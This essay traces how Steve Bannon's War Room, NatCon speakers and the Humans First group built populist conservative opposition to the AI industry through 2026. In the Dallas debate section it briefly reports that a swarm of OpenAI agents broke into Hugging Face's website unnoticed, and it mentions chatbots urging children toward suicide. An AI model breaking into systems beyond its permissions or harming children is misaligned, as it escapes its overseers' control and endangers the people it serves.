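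Libertarians thought Hawley was trying to stop the process that had made the country rich. In *Conservatives Are Freaked Out About AI, Self-Driving Cars, Trans People Owning Guns*, Gillespie described America as a society that renews itself through creative destruction, with new businesses and habits displacing old ones. He found it ironic that conservatives had sided with the labour left, which opposes almost any invention that puts someone out of work. On this view, a law reserving lorries for human drivers would protect a visible group but harm everyone who buys the goods they deliver, as well as people who would have held jobs that the law prevents from being created. Gillespie also pointed out that Silicon Valley's donors had backed Trump in 2024 because he promised to remove Joe Biden's restrictions on AI, and that Trump had mostly done so.

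Past experience favours Gillespie, since earlier waves of automation did not leave most people permanently without work. Miller has the best reply, which is that past experience is a poor guide if AI can do the new jobs too. Hawley's list of protected occupations is harder to defend, because it would apply just as strictly to an ordinary self-driving lorry, which could not do those new jobs.

### Bannon on the last afternoon

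Bannon spoke in the final plenary session on 4 September. According to Nguyen, he conceded that AI might have "tremendous upsides" but compared it to a bottomless pit whose dangers nobody understood. He mocked Silicon Valley's engineers as "folks on the spectrum" and questioned their loyalty to the United States because some of them talk of replacing countries with online networks. "I don't want them making decisions for the American people," he said, and the crowd applauded.

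AI was only a small part of Bannon's speech. *NatCon Day 3* (DeSanto, 2025), a report for a University of Michigan student paper, summarised the speech entirely as foreign policy, and The Daily Signal reported his demand for a "hard decouple" from China without mentioning AI. Bannon also said that a global war had already begun, which made the AI companies' argument about China even harder for him to dismiss. Michael Toscano, director of the Family First Technology Initiative, addressed that argument more directly in his own talk. He said Americans were being told to give up everything to beat China, including a happier future for their children. He recommended an alliance with trade unions because they have long experience of dealing with new machines.

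That evening Altman, Zuckerberg and about twenty other technology leaders dined with Trump at the White House, a few blocks away.

### How much of this came from War Room

War Room could plausibly have influenced the conference. Bannon had attacked transhumanism since February 2021, and by 2025 it was a main theme at NatCon. Some of the arguments match closely. Allen warned in 2023 that AI tutors could brainwash children, and Miller said they would give the industry control over future generations. Bannon had told The Harvard Salient that entry-level office jobs would soon be gone, and Hawley made much the same prediction. All four described the technologists' hopes as a false religion.

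The timing supports this explanation less than it first appears to. In July 2024, after War Room had been attacking transhumanism for more than three years, Frederick still told a NatCon audience that conservatives should build their own AI. Over the next fourteen months, technology founders gained a place in Trump's government, House Republicans tried to block state AI laws, and reporters obtained internal Meta rules that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. These events could have turned national conservatives against the industry without Bannon's help. But War Room joined the fight over state laws, and Hawley celebrated the result at NatCon. The programme may therefore have influenced the conference more by helping to win that vote than by its years of broadcasts on transhumanism.

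The shared vocabulary also has other possible sources. Neither Hawley nor Miller mentioned Bannon, Allen or War Room in his prepared text, and neither used Bannon's favourite terms, such as "broligarchs" and "techno-feudalism". Hawley took his job forecast from an AI executive, almost certainly Amodei, who had made the same prediction that May. The idea that people are creatures and not gods is a Christian teaching much older than War Room. Hawley's religious language came from the Bible, including Paul's image of treasure in jars of clay, and Miller quoted Pope Leo XIV, who had said that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

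Hawley's record makes him an especially poor example of War Room's influence. He investigated Google and Facebook as Missouri's attorney general before entering the Senate in 2019, and published *The Tyranny of Big Tech* in 2021. In September 2023 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, proposed requiring developers of advanced AI models to get a licence from an independent body. Much of his NatCon speech repeated his older complaints about addictive phones, surveillance and the platforms' power over speech. It is unclear whether he or Bovard had discussed AI on War Room before the conference. Even if Hawley had, that would only show he had contact with the programme, since he had reached his main conclusions without it.

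After giving his talk, Miller discussed it with Allen in an interview for War Room. He had followed AI for 35 years, since working on neural networks as a graduate student, and had written about its dangers for about ten. He is also a long-standing participant in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. After the conference he urged others in the movement to seek allies on the right. Allen had also recently interviewed Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. In these cases, AI safety researchers brought the arguments about extinction to War Room.

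Other people at NatCon had explanations for the hostility that did not involve Bannon. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and spoke on Toscano's panel, traced it to years in which conservatives believed, rightly in his view, that technology companies were colluding to silence them. He told Nguyen that Musk had then lost social conservatives by releasing sexualised chatbots. Ball feared that some of his friends on the right wanted "a sort of religious war" rather than a discussion of how to make chatbots safer for children. Toscano and Clare Morell, who also spoke on the panel, came from family-policy institutes that had campaigned for years to protect children online.

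Bovard told Brooks, in *What to watch in the National Conservatism Conference that's shaken the right*, that in an earlier dispute over NatCon she had been "reflecting a lot of what the younger conservatives were feeling". War Room probably contributed to the mood in 2025, since many NatCon attendees belong to its natural audience, but Bannon was the only speaker at the conference whose position clearly depended on it.

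### Hall on job losses and basic income

Wynton Hall is another link between War Room and the conference, though a weak one. He sat on Miller's panel in September 2025 and was a guest on War Room in March 2026, so the War Room appearance cannot explain what he said at NatCon. He also works for the website that Bannon used to run, so the two men could have shared ideas outside both the programme and the conference.

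The March interview shows a disagreement among the populists. Hall warned that fear of job losses was being used to push a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Miller also hated the idea and had told Sankar that the industry was planning a form of communism based on it. But Miller believed that superintelligence would almost certainly cause mass unemployment and that the companies planned to deal with it through basic income. If Hall was right, populists who repeated the most frightening job forecasts, as Bannon and Hawley had, were helping to promote a policy they opposed.

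The forecasts could be both accurate and politically useful to supporters of basic income. In that case, populists would need another way to support people without work. Hawley proposed reserving jobs for humans by law, which would avoid dependence on government payments but give up much of the extra output AI could produce.

### NatCon in 2026

Hazony's movement held another NatCon in Jerusalem, which opened on October 6, 2026, according to ICC Jerusalem's *National Conservatism Conference*. The speakers included Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich. Mohammadi described a right that was now split over Israel and the war with Iran. It is unclear how much the speakers discussed AI, and a conference in Israel would be a poor measure of American opinion anyway. Conservatives in the United States were still divided over AI regulation that autumn, as Smith (2026) reported in *AI loses a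 Dallas debate*.

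## From broadcasts to an organised campaign, October 2025 to December 2026

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, appeared on a War Room episode called "Revolt of the Luddites". The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and their name is usually an insult for people who fear progress. War Room used it to describe a revolt of the people against an elite.

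Tegmark's basic argument is an engineering one: nobody should yet build a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything, because nobody knows how to control it. That applies equally to a charity or an elected government. But Tegmark also cited a poll about what people want. If most Americans don't want superintelligence and a few companies are building it anyway, those companies are defying the public. Bannon had been saying much the same about technology billionaires since January 2025, so Tegmark's warning fitted easily into his programme.

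The two versions of the problem have different solutions. Someone who mainly objects to the power of four or five men might want to break up their companies. That would not make an uncontrollable machine safer, and it could leave more laboratories racing each other.

The institute's polls support the claim about public opinion. In October 2025 it surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes a later survey, in which 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements and strongly preferred a "pro-human" future to a race to replace people. Few respondents would pick replacement from such a pair, so the result is weak evidence of how much economic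 growth they would give up to avoid it.

On 22 October 2025 the institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Bannon signed, alongside the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. The condition about public support already reflected part of the populist argument. Bannon's signature marked a change for War Room, since Allen had treated talk of extinction in 2023 as a distraction from nearer dangers.

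### The break with White House policy

In December 2025 Congress again refused to block state AI laws, this time in the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened some states with the loss of broadband money and called for a draft federal law that would leave child-protection rules in place. The White House used the same arguments that supporters of the ban had made that summer. But a president can't repeal state laws this way, so the order was weaker than the clause the Senate had removed in July.

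Bannon's objection that month was largely about Trump's political survival. He warned that a fast, lightly regulated expansion of AI was a trap that would unite left and right against the president, according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*, which summarised an Axios report. He reasoned that AI could ruin the working-class voters who had put Trump in office.

On 19 January 2026 Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, White House correspondent of The Daily Signal, came on War Room to explain who was competing for Trump's attention. Perrotta (2026), in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*, summarised her account of four coalitions. The accelerationists, led by Marc Andreessen, wanted faster development. Three others opposed them:

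- Populists wanted to protect jobs and rebuild manufacturing.
- A national security group feared Chinese influence in AI.
- Pro-family groups were worried about chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves, and about deepfake pornography.

Bannon called it the most vicious fight he had seen in Washington. Mitchell's scheme suggests that the White House could satisfy some of its critics separately. Child-safety exemptions might be enough for many pro-family groups, and limits on selling chips to China might be enough for the security group, but neither would protect office jobs. The scheme has no separate category for people who feared losing control of superintelligence, or for Allen's religious objections to transhumanism. War Room had spent years on those religious objections, but the coalitions that mattered inside the White House had formed around more ordinary concerns.

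By March Bannon was attacking Trump's plans directly. According to AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns*, he used his programme to call AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind" and criticise the administration's pledge to spend billions on powering it.

### The Declaration and Humans First

Safety organisations were meanwhile setting up projects that populists could join. Tegmark spent months inviting people from left and right to a private meeting in New Orleans, which led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. Randi Weingarten, the head of a large teachers' union, missed the meeting but helped draft the Declaration. She told The Verge that her union and the institute had been on parallel tracks "for quite a while without knowing it". The Declaration's priorities included keeping humans in charge and making AI companies accountable. Bannon, the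 left-wing Vermont senator Bernie Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader all endorsed it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cautioned that the new allies did not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

Humans First came from a different safety group, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that researches AI risk and lobbies. Allen met its leaders, Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, in 2025, and says they began discussing a new organisation that summer. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Zhang and a colleague incorporated Humans First in California in January 2026. The Center also gave it a start-up loan, which it was to repay from donations.

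At first the group called itself nonpartisan and had separate coalitions for left and right. The right-wing coalition was led by Amy Kremer, a veteran of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the Obama years, who helped organise the rally that preceded the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021. An early campaign in Florida supported Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI Bill of Rights, and Spitfire News reported that Kremer and a county Republican official were to join Allen on the steps of the state capitol. By the summer Kremer chaired the whole organisation, which now described itself as a "conservative social movement". Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* quoted her on the technology billionaires around Trump: "All they care about is power and control and money."

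Other conservatives thought the label was false. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Kremer was, knowingly or not, the face of a movement that effective altruists had launched. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* accused the group of using a leftist network to set up its protests. Curtis's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) called the group's description of itself a lie. Curtis relied on a Fox News review that found that the group's first listed employees were staff of the Center for AI Safety, and that an Illinois chapter of the Green Party had organised one of the group's protests.

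The records show that Humans First did not begin as a spontaneous conservative movement, and its change of label within months was bound to raise suspicion, but there is no evidence in them that someone else dictated its conservatives' views. Bannon had been attacking transhumanism on air for almost five years before the group existed. Allen said in NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* that he had "not been head-hunted and stooged" and that any attempt to tell him what to say would fail. The Center denied acting for effective altruists and wrote that the less influence they had on AI safety, the better.

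### The May letter and the June order

In May 2026 Humans First organised the letter in which more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him to control the release of the most powerful AI models. They wanted an executive order, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The signers included Bannon, Kremer, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Michael Toscano, who had spoken at NatCon. About three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*.

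The letter asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous models before release. It pointed out that the government already controls nuclear materials and certifies aircraft, and said that AI could now, or soon would, help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. The rest was closer to War Room's usual language, with the signers writing that America had not become great by letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public. Bannon told Axios that the letter "takes us next level".

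The comparison with aircraft is reasonable in principle, but inspectors can test an aeroplane against failures that engineers understand well. There is no agreed test that shows an AI model to be safe, so officials would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Opponents of licensing also argue that it favours large companies, which can pay for lawyers and wait for approval. If so, licensing could strengthen the few men Bannon wanted to restrain.

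According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, the prevailing view in the White House was that America would win the AI race through light regulation. Even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* reported that Trump's team also expected AI to create "a lot" of new jobs. But the White House was already considering stronger oversight when the letter arrived, because the models were becoming more powerful.

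In early June Fortune (2026) described War Room as running "episode after episode" against the AI companies over issues including copyright theft and job losses. In its view, pressure from Trump's base, from Sanders and from some AI executives was weakening Trump's support for deregulation. Trump's executive order that month gave the signers only part of what they wanted. It called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

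The government then acted more strictly than the order suggested. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice. Bannon had asked for a rule that applied to every powerful model, but the government's approach was closer to case-by-case intervention. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

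### Data centres and the Dallas debate

Data centres gave the campaign something local to oppose. Humans First called a national day of protest for 18 July, and Volcovici and Baertlein (2026), in *US data center protests go national as backlash grows*, reported plans for at least 125 locations, the first coordinated national effort of its kind. Press coverage described small crowds. In *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*, a sympathetic reporter for The New Republic counted dozens of people in the rain at Kenilworth, New Jersey. Fox News found thin crowds in footage from five other protests.

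Politicians still took the issue seriously. Advertisements criticising data centres had appeared in more than 70 congressional races since 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict some projects they would once have welcomed.

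Bannon backed a proposal by Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat in the House, to ban the construction of new data centres. The Jerusalem Post reported that he thought his disagreements with them over subjects such as immigration would not matter if the country got AI wrong. Sanders's bill had no co-sponsors in the Senate, and only 14 Democrats supported the House version. Trump wrote that a community would refuse data centres only if it wanted to be "backwards and poor". A construction ban is poorly targeted as an AI safety measure, since it would block new data centres meant for harmless software while allowing existing ones to be used to train dangerous models.

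On 9 September Allen, by then War Room's former transhumanism editor, debated in Dallas with Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Palantir. Trump was about to address a Republican convention across town. As Smith reported, Lonsdale placed AI in an American tradition of economic growth through new technology: "We have Kitty Hawk, we have 747s, we built the railroads." He said he was obsessed with civil liberties, and blamed some of the hostility to AI on Chinese propaganda. Allen replied that this claim rested partly on a report about 200 accounts that hardly anyone had seen.

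Lonsdale's appeal to history is the stronger part of his case, and it resembles Gillespie's answer to Hawley. But the 747 is an awkward example. The government had to certify it before it could carry passengers, and Humans First wanted something similar for AI.

Allen described a data centre as an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants", meaning that companies were training software there to take American jobs and watch American workers. He called this "the greater replacement", a play on the "great replacement", the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. A year earlier, at NatCon, Miller had compared superintelligent systems to immigrants. In Dallas, Allen also compared opposing a data centre to opposing a mosque, saying the people inside "don't want the same future I do". Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating 'Algorithmic Immigrants'*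 called his examples extremely racist.

The comparison also describes AI poorly, because immigrants are people with rights and wages of their own, while a company owns its software and decides where to use it. Allen had a stronger point about responsibility. He said prosecutors would charge a company's employees if they whispered to a child to kill himself, so a company should not escape blame because a chatbot did it. He could also cite a real loss of control from July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the website of Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone noticing at the time.

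Smith thought Allen dominated the debate, and Gizmodo, judging only by applause, thought the crowd moved towards him. The audience was hard-right, so the evening is better evidence of how well populist language suits this subject than of what Republicans in general think. Allen said the only solution was intervention by "big daddy gummint", whereas in 2023 he had mostly advised people to refuse the technology themselves.

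### Bannon and Sanders in Washington

Six days later, on 15 September, the Future of Life Institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just published an essay promising to slow work on the most advanced AI systems, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed it. The day before the assembly, Trump had responded by calling fears of extinction "a hoax" and rejecting new federal limits.

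Bannon took the stage straight after Sanders and praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk". Barrett (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* that both thought Washington was moving too slowly. They also objected to the power of a few billionaires, and Bannon repeated his complaint that the companies wanted the public to cover their losses.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about who should act. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted Congress to legislate and planned a bill to ban superintelligence. Bannon preferred an executive order because he expected legislation to be "enormously complicated and take a while". He was probably right about Congress, since the House was about to leave until after the November elections. But an executive order depended on the president, who had dismissed the danger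 the day before.

China is a harder problem for this alliance. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was open to some regulation but ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose the race". The obvious reply is a treaty that would also bind China, which Miller had proposed at NatCon. But such a treaty is hard to reconcile with the "hard decouple" from China that Bannon demanded there.

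### The September accord

On 29 September, two weeks after the Assembly, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Its standards were voluntary, though CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported the claim that they were morally binding and "almost like a constitution". The accord provided for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

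It is unclear how Bannon responded to the accord or the June order, but neither met the standard he had set in May, when he said "we must have mandatory testing and government approval". Outside review of a developer's work is a real concession, but because the accord is voluntary, a company can ignore a bad review and release its model anyway.

In October, Humans First published a wider platform, "America First AI Policy", which included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Export controls would help answer the argument about China, which Bannon had struggled with in 2025, and visa restrictions continued his quarrel with Musk over foreign engineers. These measures suit an America First audience better than a worldwide ban does, but they would not require an American laboratory to prove that its next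 model was safe.

On 3 December the White House set the accord's first deadlines. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire their own outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will still decide whether to release a model, unless the government steps in again as it did in June.
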